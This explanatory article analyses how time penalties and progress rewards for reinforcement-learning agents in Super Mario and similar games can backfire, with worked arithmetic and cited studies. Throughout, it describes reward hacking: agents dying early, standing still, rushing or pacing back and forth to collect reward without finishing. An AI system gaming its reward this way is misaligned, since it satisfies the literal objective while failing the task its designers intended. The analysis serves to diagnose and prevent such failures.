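# Time penalties and progress rewards for agents in platform games: how they fail and how to check them

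## How an agent is rewarded for playing a platform game

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past pits and enemies toward an exit, are a common test for the method, especially Super Mario Bros.

An agent that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the exit, so designers add two terms to the reward for finishing the level. A *time penalty* is a small negative reward for each step or each tick of the game clock. A *progress reward* is given for getting closer to the end of the level, which in practice usually means moving right. Each takes one line of code but is easy to get wrong. With badly chosen numbers, the agent can earn more reward by jumping into the first pit, or by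 pacing in front of a wall, than by finishing the level.

### One attempt at one level

An *agent* playing World 1-1, the opening level of Super Mario Bros., is a program that chooses the game inputs and learns from reward. It typically sees the screen and picks a combination of buttons many times a second. The Nintendo controller allows 256 combinations, but most are useless, so people train agents with shorter lists. DI-engine's *Gym-Super-Mario-Bros* documentation describes lists of five, seven and twelve combinations, and only the list of five has no way to move left.

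The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be to jump when an enemy is two tiles ahead. Training changes the policy but not the game.

An *episode* is one attempt at the level. It ends when Mario reaches the flag at the far right, when he dies, or when the countdown runs out. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over that episode, except that later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1:

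G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

DI-engine's example set-up and *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (Ponnock and Ho, 2026) both use a discount factor of γ = 0.99. This reduces a reward's value by only 1% per step, but the reduction compounds. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and a reward 250 steps away keeps 8%. If reaching the flag earns a reward of 50 and takes 250 steps, that reward is worth about 4 at the start of the level.

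The *completion rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the end of the level. The designer does not use it in training, but checks it afterwards to see whether the reward worked.

### Why the flag alone teaches so little

Suppose a level has ten hazards, and random button presses get past each of them one time in five. The agent reaches the flag about once in ten million episodes. If only reaching the flag is rewarded, every other episode earns zero, whether Mario died at the first hazard or the ninth, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one above another. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020), the search for a better policy becomes a random walk where the return is flat, and the experience that simple exploration strategies need can, in some cases, grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the game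 state.

The remedy is *shaping*, which guides learning with rewards beyond the one for the goal itself. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) notes that a reward in principle only has to specify the task, but that in practice people add hints about how to do it. The paper proves that suitable hints can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs.

Ponnock and Ho rebuilt Mario's World 1-1 as a grid of 212 by 14 tiles. Their simplest version had only ground, pipes, gaps and a staircase. It rewarded steps to the right and reaching the flag, and penalized death. A deep Q-network, which is a neural network that estimates the return to expect from each action, trained on it for 10,000 episodes and won 10.6% of the last 500. In a second version, which added blocks and small rewards for hitting them, the same kind of network won 93.4%. Ponnock and Ho attribute the first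 result to deaths, which filled the network's store of past experience and left too few successes to learn from. They may well be right, but the second version also let the network see nearby blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added rewards. Three simpler algorithms that keep their estimates in a table won at least 98.8% of episodes on the first version, so how much shaping an agent needs depends a good deal on how it learns.

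Shaping can also mislead the agent. Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants and not how to achieve it. A reward for moving right specifies how, which helps on most of the level but steers the agent the wrong way wherever the route doubles back. Shaping rewards based on changes in a *potential function* (a function that assigns a number to each game state) don't change which policy is best, but most hand-written shaping rewards lack this guarantee.

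### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the task specification, since the learning algorithm did what it was built to do.

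Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a test. Write J₁(π) for the return that policy π can expect under the reward the designer wrote (the proxy), and J₂(π) for its return under the reward that captures what the designer wants (the true reward). The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

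The proxy reward and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a level is 200 tiles long with the flag at the end, the proxy gives 1 point per tile, and the true reward gives 1 point for reaching the flag. The first policy sprints and dies at tile 190 in every episode. The second reaches the flag in half its episodes and gets stuck at tile 20 in the rest. The first policy averages 190 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, while the second averages 110 and 0.5.

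This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy counts, including those that act partly at random, no pair of rewards passes unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. So nearly any shaped reward is hackable in theory, and that alone does not make it a bad reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a reward is hackable does not tell us whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead sets a threshold using a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer could fall back on. It counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy earns.

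The strict test is still more useful for a platform game, because a designer can use it to search for a policy that finishes less often than another but gets more reward. If such a policy exists and is easy to learn, the reward has a problem.

### The reward in gym-super-mario-bros

Many people who train an agent on Mario never write a reward at all. They install gym-super-mario-bros, a software package that Christian Kauten published in 2018, and take the reward that comes with it. *Personalized Path Recourse for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) did so for its main goal, and *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took the same three terms as its single-objective default. The formula, from PyPI's *gym-super-mario-bros* page, is

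r = v + c + d.

Here v is the change in Mario's x position over the step, positive when he moves right and negative when he moves left. The term c is the change in the game clock, which penalizes standing still. The term d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The package clips the sum to the range −15 to 15. The formula is meant to reward going as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying.

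Anyone who copies the formula should check the sign of c. The page defines c as the clock reading before the step minus the reading after. Mario's clock counts down, so this makes c positive on a tick, but the same page lists a tick as c < 0, which is clearly the intended sign.

The formula adds all three terms, so it fixes how much each counts relative to the others. The penalty for dying equals the penalty for 15 units of clock time, or the reward for 15 units of x. The page doesn't give the units of x, but they are almost certainly pixels, because ALF, another reinforcement-learning library, computes Mario's horizontal position as one byte times 256 plus a second byte, and the screen is 256 pixels wide. A tile in this game is 16 pixels across, so dying cancels the reward for slightly less than one tile of progress.

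A clock unit differs from both an agent step and a second. *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration* (2018), which used the Super Nintendo remake for training, equates the timer's 400 units with 2,394 agent steps, or about six steps per unit. If the same rate holds for the original, an agent that stands still for 15 clock units does so for about 90 steps. Running the whole clock down subtracts 400 from the reward, as much as the agent earns by advancing 25 tiles.

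The reward r has no term for reaching the flag, and this omission matters more than any of these rates. The package records whether Mario reached the flag as flag_get, but only in a separate info dictionary that isn't used to compute the reward. In World 1-1, where Ponnock and Ho place the flag at column 198, progress along the whole level earns about 3,170. If we ignore discounting and the clock, a policy that always dies one tile short of the flag has a completion rate of 0%, but it earns only about 1% less than a policy that always finishes. It loses 16 for the tile and 15 for the death.

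An early death is different because the agent loses the reward it could have earned by moving further right. That loss discourages the agent from falling into the first pit far more than the −15 penalty does. The default reward works where it does because the flag is at the right-hand end and the path to it is mostly open.

Raising the death penalty in the formula has almost no effect if the clip stays in place, because the reward for a single step cannot fall below −15. Likewise, a flag bonus of 50 added before the clip would shrink to 15 at most. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, a version that reports each part of the reward separately, lists death at −25. With the clip, this is equivalent to −15, but a user who adds up the parts without clipping penalizes death more than the original package does.

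Other designers do pay for the flag. plangym, a package built on top of Kauten's, by default replaces his reward with its own, which includes 100 for flag_get. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, pay for each new stretch of 16 tiles, once only, and add a bonus for winning. The prices vary widely:

| Set-up | Progress | Time | Death | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (package default) | 1 per unit of x | −1 per clock unit | −15 | none |
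| Ponnock and Ho | 0.5 per step right | −0.1 per step standing still | −50 | 100 |
| Arimura and colleagues | 1 per new 16-tile stretch | none | none | 5 |
| *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration* | none | none | none | 50 |

The arithmetic behind a reward is worth checking even when the reward has been published. Ponnock and Ho put the total for crossing their level at about 49.5, half the value of the flag, but 198 columns at 0.5 each come to 99. Their results support the larger figure. On the bare level, an agent that won practically every episode had an average return of 193.9, or about 94 without the 100 for the flag. Progress was therefore worth nearly as much as winning, though their agents mostly won anyway.

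### A level for the arithmetic

Real levels make for messy sums. No game contains the following level, which exists only to keep the arithmetic simple.

The flag is 200 tiles from the start. The agent reaches a pit at step 10 and either jumps it or dies. A wall stands at tile 120, and the only way past it is to go back 20 tiles to a springboard. A run without mistakes takes 250 steps, with 240 for movement, including the 20 tiles back and the 20 forward again, and 10 for jumps. The limit is 1,000 steps. The agent's reward is 50 for reaching the flag and −15 for dying.

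Before any shaping, then, three simple policies earn the following.

| Policy | Return, no discount | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run to the flag | 50 | 4.1 |
| Fall into the pit at step 10 | −15 | −13.6 |
| Stand still until the limit | 0 | 0 |

The rewards rank the outcomes correctly at either discount factor, with the clean run highest. But an agent early in training has never completed a clean run. It has only fallen into the pit or stood still, and standing still gives the higher return. Designers are therefore tempted to add a penalty for time and a reward for distance.

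### The goal before the reward

The designer's first step comes before either of those. It is to write down what the agent should achieve and how to measure it, with no mention of reward. *RDA* (2026) builds this order into its formal statement of the problem. The designer supplies an instruction I describing the intended behaviour, and there is a score function S that compares a trained policy with the instruction. Only then does the search for a reward R begin, and the best reward is the one that maximises

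S(L(E, R), I),

where L is the learning algorithm and E the game. The reward is a means of producing a policy, and the score belongs to the policy.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that people commonly design rewards by trial and error, and that the correct reward is rarely clear in advance. Trial and error is acceptable if designers can detect errors using a measure other than the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) separates the measure of success from the reward in a small test task. Success is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry, while the candidate rewards put different weights on hunger and thirst.

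Return cannot replace that outside measure. On Ponnock and Ho's full level, with enemies, two algorithms averaged returns of 173.9 and 173.3, a difference well within the variation between training runs, but the first won 94.9% of its episodes and the second won 86.5%.

Measuring an agent's performance takes as much care as designing its reward. Arimura and colleagues report win rates on levels the agent never trained on, but they count a level as won if any one of ten attempts reaches the goal. This shows whether the agent can finish a level but overstates how reliably it does so. They also take short episodes as a sign of speed only when they check the win rate too, because an agent that dies quickly also has short episodes.

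For the invented level, the note might read: "The agent should reach the flag within 1,000 steps, on one life. We measure the share of 500 episodes, one attempt each, that end at the flag. If agents have equal shares, we prefer the one that takes fewer steps in its finished episodes."

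## Adding a time penalty: early death, standing still and haste

According to the note for the invented level, finishing in fewer steps is better, so a penalty per step seems an obvious addition. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 from the reward at every step until the episode ends. Reaching the flag still adds 50, dying still subtracts 15, and running out of time brings no penalty beyond the one for each step.

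| Policy | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run to the flag, 250 steps | 25 | −5.1 |
| Jump into the pit at step 10 | −16 | −14.5 |
| Stand still until the limit | −100 | −10.0 |
| Honest attempt that dies at the last jump, step 250 | −40 | −10.4 |

The clean run ranks first in both columns. But an agent early in training can't yet complete one, so what it learns depends on how the other three rows rank, which changes with the discount factor.

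### Early death

With no discounting (γ = 1), dying in the pit now gives a far higher return than standing still, whereas the reverse was true before the penalty was added. Death stops the penalties, so a short episode has an advantage even when it ends in failure. The agent avoids the same penalty for each step it saves, whether it shortens the episode by dying or by running well.

Suppose the agent can reach the flag with probability p, and an honest attempt takes 250 steps whether it succeeds or dies at the last jump. The attempt beats the pit when

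25p − 40(1 − p) > −16,

which gives p > 24/65, or about 37%. An agent that finishes one attempt in three would earn more by jumping into the first pit. (The threshold is lower if failed attempts end sooner. If they end at step 125, it is 22%.)

The same sum works for other levels. Write c for the cost per step, T for the length of an honest attempt, k for the step at which the agent can first die, F for the flag reward and D for the death penalty. Trying beats dying early when

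p > c(T − k) / (F + D).

The threshold rises in proportion to c. Once c passes 65/240, or about 0.27, even a perfect run returns less than the pit.

When the penalty is very small, the problem is standing still. With no penalty, standing still returns 0, and trying to finish the level beats that only if the agent succeeds more than 23% of the time. Raising the penalty c lowers the return from standing still, so this threshold falls until c reaches about 0.015. At that point standing still and falling into the pit both return about −15.2, and trying is worthwhile at a success rate of 6%. Above 0.015, the pit returns more than standing still, and the threshold rises again. On this level, a penalty of 0.015 is therefore much better than no penalty, but a penalty of 0.1 is worse than none.

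### Standing still

Discounting limits the total time penalty. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step never adds up to more than 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, however long the episode lasts. Dying at step 10 lowers the return by 13.6, not counting the time penalty. The same rewards that made the pit attractive therefore now make standing still better than dying in it.

The agent needs less skill to get out of this trap, since a success rate of 8% makes an attempt better than standing still. But it also has less to gain, because a perfect run returns only 4.9 more than standing still. At a success rate of 10%, an attempt returns only about 0.1 more on average, and ordinary variation between episodes can easily hide a difference that small.

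A quick check is therefore to compare c/(1 − γ) with the death penalty. The agent does better by standing still if c/(1 − γ) is smaller, and by dying if it is larger and the time limit is long. With γ = 0.999, c/(1 − γ) is 100, standing still for 1,000 steps returns −63, and jumping into the pit returns −15.8. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 thus makes the agent jump into the pit instead of standing still, although people usually treat the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm.

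### Haste

A time penalty can also do harm after the agent has learned to finish. Suppose the level has ten places where the agent can either leap at once, with a 4% risk of death, or spend 30 steps crossing safely. A run with ten leaps takes 250 steps and a run with ten safe crossings takes 550, which is well inside the limit.

With γ = 1, each safe crossing lowers the return by 3. A death lowers it by at most 65, the difference between the flag's 50 and the −15 for dying, so a 4% risk of death lowers the expected return by at most 2.6. The agent therefore gets a higher expected return by leaping every time, even though it then finishes only 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of its episodes and could finish all of them by crossing safely.

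In the designer's note, completion came first and speed only broke ties. The penalty instead sets a rate at which the agent can trade completion for speed. The resulting haste is harder to notice than early death or standing still, because the agent looks skilled and its successful runs are fast.

### Cases

A student project at Florida International University seems to have run into early death in a maze game. In *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, Perez describes rewarding Pac-Man for eating pellets and ghosts, and penalizing him for getting caught and for living too long. The team added the penalty for living too long because they wanted him to complete levels quickly. In the first test, Pac-Man sat still until he saw a ghost and then ran straight at it.

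Perez blames the rewards, and the time penalty is the most likely cause. But the account is informal and doesn't give the reward values, training length or number of runs. The agent's waiting for a ghost also doesn't fit this explanation well, because an agent that had fully learned to limit the penalty by dying early would go looking for one. Perhaps training hadn't got very far.

Clear cases from platform games are harder to find, perhaps because of the rewards used there. Ponnock and Ho subtract 0.1 only for steps on which Mario stands still, so an agent that keeps moving has no time penalty to escape by dying. They also chose the size of their progress reward partly to keep the agent from learning to die immediately. In gym-super-mario-bros, a moving agent does lose reward as the clock runs, but if it dies early, it misses out on further reward for moving right.

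*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) takes a similar approach in Mario Kart Wii, a racing game. Its agent loses 0.01 per frame only while its speed is below 65 km/h. If it stays below that speed for more than 80 frames, the episode ends with a reward of −10. The per-frame penalties in one stall can add up to about 0.8 before the cut-off, much less than the 10 lost when the episode ends, so the agent has no reason to stall on purpose to escape them. Penalizing only low speed removes most of the incentive to die early, but it also removes most of the pressure to find a faster route.

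### The sign of the reward per step

Early death and looping both follow from the sign of the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect in a kind of imitation learning where a second network estimates how likely it is that an action came from an expert's demonstration, and a formula turns the estimate into a reward. Whatever the expert did, one common formula encourages the agent to prolong the episode because it produces only positive rewards, and another encourages the agent to end it because it produces only negative ones.

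The cause is an assumption, seldom written down, that every step after an episode ends gives zero reward. Zero is worse than a positive reward but better than a negative one.

Kostrikov and colleagues show how positive rewards can favor a detour, using three states in a row with the goal last. The expert takes two steps forward. Another policy steps forward, back and forward again before it finishes, so it collects the first step's reward twice. With γ = 0.99, the direct route has the higher return only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. In their example it is about 63%, so the detour's return is clearly higher.

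The invented level behaves the same way. If the penalty of 0.1 per step is changed to a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ is set to 1, a clean run returns 75 and standing still returns 100.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works will avoid any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, but will take such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative. Shifting the whole range of rewards down to between −1 and 0 is enough to change the first behaviour into the second. In a task that never ends, the same shift would make no difference, because it would lower the return of every policy equally. A platform game can end, so subtracting a constant from the reward at each step can change which policy is best.

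In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) measured the effect in five small gridworlds. In one test they gave agents the same reward on every step, so it contained no information about the task. They trained three agents for each reward and recorded 20 episodes from each agent.

| Gridworld | What ends the episode early | Success, constant positive reward | Success, constant negative reward |
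|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though the task is to open the red one first | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

In the empty room, a constant penalty is enough because the goal is the only way out. With four doors, the agent goes to the nearest one. The paper gives its success rate there as 25% in the text, which is chance level, but 38% in the results table. Both figures are rough because only three agents were trained.

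DistShift is the closest to a platform level because the agent can die in it. With a constant penalty, the agent reached the goal in 65% of episodes. A penalty that also reflected what the expert did raised this to 85%, and a reward that could be positive or negative raised it to 97%. So information about the task weakens the bias but doesn't necessarily remove it.

In some games the bias is useful. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air, a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score because longer episodes mean higher scores. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that training went better when losing a life counted as the end of the episode. Almost all rewards in Atari games are positive, so the agent learned to avoid losing lives. Platform games lack this link between survival and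 score, since Mario can stay alive at the start of the level until the clock runs out.

A reward that can be positive or negative can still teach an agent to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues describe one such formula that gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the agent's clumsy actions are easy to tell from the expert's. Agents trained with it commonly learned to end the episode early. Checking that a good run has a positive return isn't enough, because the agent's incentive depends on whether the rewards it collects at its current skill level are positive or negative.

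### An agent that cannot see the clock

Episodes also end when time runs out, and many agents get no information about how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains why this distorts what the agent learns. Two moments that differ only in the time remaining look identical to the agent, so it has to give them the same value, even if it can still reach the goal from only one of them. To the agent, timeouts seem to end episodes at random.

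Pardo and colleagues show the size of the error in a gridworld with two goals. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move subtracts 1, and staying in place subtracts nothing. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps if the agent hasn't reached either goal. They trained the agent with Q-learning, which estimates a cell's value partly from the estimated values of its neighbours, and used γ = 0.99.

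An agent that could see the time remaining learned the right policy, which is to go to the nearest goal if there is time to reach it and otherwise to stay put. An agent that couldn't see the time remaining always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time.

The arithmetic explains why. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. In cells further away, the agent without a clock finds that the episode ends after one move in three, so the value of a cell is

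v = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 × v of the best neighbour) + ⅓(−1).

This gives 31.3 for a cell two steps from the goal, 19.7 for three steps and 12.0 for four. The calculation assigns some of the goal's value to cells from which no agent can reach it. An agent four steps away can't arrive in three moves. If it tries, it receives three time penalties and no goal reward, so the true value of setting off is about −3.

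The correct policy in this gridworld depends only on the starting position, so the agent could follow it without a clock, but the missing clock corrupted its learning. In other tasks the agent needs a clock to act well. Pardo and colleagues built a second environment in which a car waits in a slow queue, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a fatal collision 10% of the time. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. The agent with a clock learned to overtake when time was short, while agents without one settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves at each position.

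A Mario player does the same when the countdown is low. This kind of haste is sensible because a timeout would end the attempt anyway. An agent can learn to hurry at the right moments only if it can tell how much time is left. Ponnock and Ho's agents couldn't learn this because they get Mario's position, the phase of his jump and, in the fuller versions, nearby tiles, but no clock.

*The PlayStation Reinforcement Learning Environment (PSXLE)* (Purves, Cangea and Veličković, 2019) describes a set-up for Kula World, a game in which the player rolls a ball along floating platforms and must finish before a countdown ends. A designer can add the remaining time to what the agent observes. Purves and colleagues expect the agent to learn that moves made with little time left will probably lead to a negative reward, and to change its behaviour accordingly.

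Some time limits aren't part of the game. A trainer may cut every episode at 1,000 steps just to give the agent more fresh starts. For such limits, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm add the estimated value of the state where the cut fell, as if play had continued, rather than treat the cut as an ending with no further reward. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

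An agent that stands still avoids all time penalties after step 1,000 if the algorithm treats the cut as an ending, but not if it treats the cut as an interruption. With γ = 0.99, the difference at the start of the level is negligible, but with γ = 0.999, treating the cut as an interruption raises the expected discounted penalty for standing still from 63 to 100.

### When a plain time penalty works

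In spite of all this, a time penalty can work very well alone. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target and compared three rewards:

- The guiding reward charged the agent for its distance from the target and paid 1 for each step inside it.
- The contact reward paid 1 for each step inside the target and nothing elsewhere.
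- The minimum-time reward was −1 on every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward on an easy and a hard version of the task, and tested the resulting policies over 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. Agents with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly and less steadily than the guided agents, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. Measured by the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents matched the guided agents on the easy version and beat them on the hard one.

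The comparison isn't perfectly even, because only the minimum-time task explicitly required the arm to slow down at the target, which may partly explain why those agents also stayed inside it longer. On two physical robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guided ones. The results are still good evidence that a distance reward can produce worse behaviour than a simple time penalty.

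For anyone copying this set-up in a platform game, it matters that the agent can end an episode only by reaching the goal. If it runs out of time, the arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the time penalty keeps accumulating, with an extra penalty for the reset. The agent gains nothing by failing early, because it still has to reach the goal. In the paper's example, an agent times out three times after 100 steps each, loses 20 for each reset, and then reaches the goal in 25 steps, for a return of −385.

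A platform game normally ends the episode when Mario dies, so the agent can stop the time penalty by dying, an option the robot arm didn't have. Matching the robot arm's setup would mean sending Mario back to the start after each death and applying the penalty until he reaches the flag.

Second, the untrained agent has to reach the goal fairly often by accident. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times a random policy hit the target in 20,000 steps predicted how well training would go. They judged ten hits to be enough. They then set up four tasks on physical robots with camera input, where random policies averaged 11 to 19 hits at the time limits they chose. Agents learned all four tasks from scratch in 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience.

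On one robot arm, random policies hit the target about 13 times with a time limit of 75 or 150 steps, but only 8 times with a limit of 750, because a long limit leaves the agent stuck for longer when it wanders somewhere useless. Vasan and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the limit as part of training.

A full platform level fails this test badly. At 250 steps per run, 20,000 steps allow 80 runs, so random button presses would have to reach the flag in about one run in eight to get ten hits. The earlier estimate for a level with ten hazards was about one in ten million. The minimum-time reward could still suit a short stretch of a level, or an agent that starts close to the flag.

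### Paying for time only at the flag

A designer who wants to keep one life per episode can remove the incentive to die early by replacing the penalty per step with a bonus for finishing sooner. When the agent reaches the flag, it receives a reward of 50 plus 0.1 for each step left before the limit. Every kind of failure, including running out of time, carries a penalty of 15.

With γ = 1, the level now looks like this, where p is again the chance that an honest attempt succeeds in 250 steps.

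| Policy | Return if a timeout costs 15 | Return if a timeout is free |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run to the flag | 125 | 125 |
| Jump into the pit at step 10 | −15 | −15 |
| Stand still until the limit | −15 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 140p − 15 | 140p − 15 |

If the penalty for a timeout is 15, giving up returns −15 however the agent does it, so trying is better if it has any chance of success. With no timeout penalty, standing still returns 0, and trying is better only if it succeeds more than 11% of the time. An agent that begins with random play succeeds far less often than that, so it learns to stand still.

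The repair is closer to the original time penalty than it looks. Suppose we had kept the penalty of 0.1 per step but also applied it to all the steps an agent had left when it failed. Every death would return −115, and a clean run would still return 25. If we then made a timeout return −115 as well and added 100 to every episode's return, we would get exactly the first column of the table. Adding a constant to each episode is harmless, unlike adding one to each step, because the agent gets the same amount however long the episode lasts.

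The repair also reduces haste. On the version of the level with ten risky leaps, a run that takes every safe crossing now returns 95. Leaping instead of taking one safe crossing adds 3 to the bonus but puts about 113 at risk, so the agent gains from a leap only if the chance of dying is below 2.7%. It no longer takes the leaps with a 4% risk. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 per step would make the agent even more careful, lowering the break-even risk to about 0.4%.

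Giving every kind of failure the same penalty is sensible, but it isn't enough if each action also carries a penalty, because an agent that is going to fail anyway still loses less reward by failing early. Purves and colleagues use both penalties in Kula World. They treat falling off the platform, hitting spikes and running out of time as the same event, with a default reward of −1, and add a constant penalty to every action. On the invented level, a timeout penalty of 15 on top of the 0.1 penalty per step would make standing still return −115, while falling into the pit would still return −16.

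Discounting weakens the timeout penalty. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 15 applied after 1,000 steps is worth less than a thousandth of a point at the start of the level. Standing still then returns almost 0, and the success rate needed to make attempting the level worthwhile goes back to 11%, as if there were no timeout penalty. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers that threshold only to about 6%.

A better remedy is to apply the penalty sooner, as the Mario Kart agent's cut-off does. If 80 steps without movement end the episode with the same −15 penalty, standing still returns −6.7 with γ = 0.99. A real attempt that ends in death at step 250 returns −1.2, so the agent does better by trying even if it always fails. The designer has to make sure that the cut-off doesn't punish necessary waiting, for example for a moving platform, and that the agent can't avoid it by moving back and forth on the spot.

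The repaired reward still shares a weakness with rewarding the flag alone. At γ = 1, every episode has the same return until the agent first finishes the level.

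## Adding a progress reward: walls, pacing and shortcuts

A bonus for finishing early gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches the flag. A progress reward gives it feedback sooner, based on how far it has travelled.

### What paying for distance achieves

In an early study, *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara (2016) trained deep Q-networks on Super Nintendo games. On Super Mario, the agent learned to finish its training level with only the game's own points as reward. This surprised them, and they attributed it to the coins and enemies that tend to appear to Mario's right, so an agent seeking points also moves towards the exit. But training took much longer than on other games. When they added a bonus based on Mario's position, the agent needed far less training.

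The evidence is thin. It covers one level, and the chart behind it shows no completion rate, only the network's average estimate of future reward, which the bonus itself raises. The same paper has a clearer example in F-Zero, a racing game that gives points only at the end of a lap, which can take more than 450 actions. An agent rewarded with points alone did no better than random play. After Bhonker and colleagues added the car's speed to the reward, agents soon learned to finish in first place.

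Later comparisons are less encouraging. Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues (2018), in *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping*, tried four rewards on World 1-1:

- the change in Mario's position
- the change in the game score
- a curiosity bonus for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly
- a reward for matching the next frame predicted by a network that had watched 15 videos of expert play

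The position reward didn't get Mario to the flag reliably. After 3 million steps of training, his average position was still 650, about a fifth of the way if the unit is pixels. The reward learned from videos produced a good policy sooner.

On Ponnock and Ho's bare level, the simpler algorithms nearly always won, but the deep Q-network seldom did. The network's average return was 13. If all its failures were deaths, it died on average about 80 columns into the 198-column level. So it learned to move right, but not to survive to the end of the level.

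The layout of the level also affects how well an agent learns from the same reward. Ponnock and Ho cut the full level into six segments and rearranged them without changing the reward. In the original order, an agent that learned from whole episodes won 94.7% of the time. In reverse order, with the final staircase first, it won 48.5%, and four of the ten training runs ended below 10%. An agent that keeps dying near the start collects little distance reward and learns little about the rest of the level. The deep Q-network won about 76% of episodes in either order, so this weakness also depends on the learning algorithm.

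### Three ways to pay for distance

A reward for moving right can be coded in at least three ways. The table shows each one on the invented level, with a reward of 1 per tile, no time penalty and no discounting. Reaching the flag still adds 50.

| Policy | Steps to the right only | Signed change in position | Change in furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run to the flag | 270 | 250 | 250 |
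| Pace at the start until the limit | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Run to the wall and stand there | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Run to the wall and pace there | about 560 | 120 | 120 |

**Steps to the right only.** A step to the left carries no penalty, so the agent can collect the reward for the same tile repeatedly. Pacing back and forth for 1,000 steps earns 500, nearly twice the 270 from a clean run. The clean run earns 270 instead of 250 because the agent collects 20 tiles a second time on its way back from the springboard. An agent that could see the clock could earn 645 by pacing for 750 steps and then finishing on the last possible step. An agent without a clock can't time that, so it keeps pacing.

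Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, endless pacing is worth only about 50, since the agent gains a tile on every other step and later tiles count for less. One tile short of the flag, finishing earns 51 and pacing earns 49.7, so the agent finishes. It would pace instead if the flag reward were 45. With γ = 0.999 and 750 steps left, pacing is worth about 264. A designer can estimate the value of endless pacing by halving the reward per tile and dividing by (1 − γ). If the result is larger than the flag reward, the agent earns more by pacing, as long as it has plenty of time.

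*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Context Representation* (2023) uses a Mario reward of this kind, with 1 for moving forward one square, 10 for finishing, −10 for dying and 0 for anything else. If the agent can step back and be rewarded twice for the same square, pacing back and forth earns more than finishing at any discount factor above about 0.96. Ponnock and Ho also reward only steps to the right, but they removed left movement from the game, so Mario can't cover the same ground twice. They argue that Mario never needs to go left to reach the flag in World 1-1. That is reasonable for World 1-1, but removing left movement would make the flag unreachable on the invented level.

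A reward for the **signed change in position** subtracts as much for a step to the left as it adds for a step to the right, as in the default reward of gym-super-mario-bros. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the agent ends up, so pacing adds nothing.

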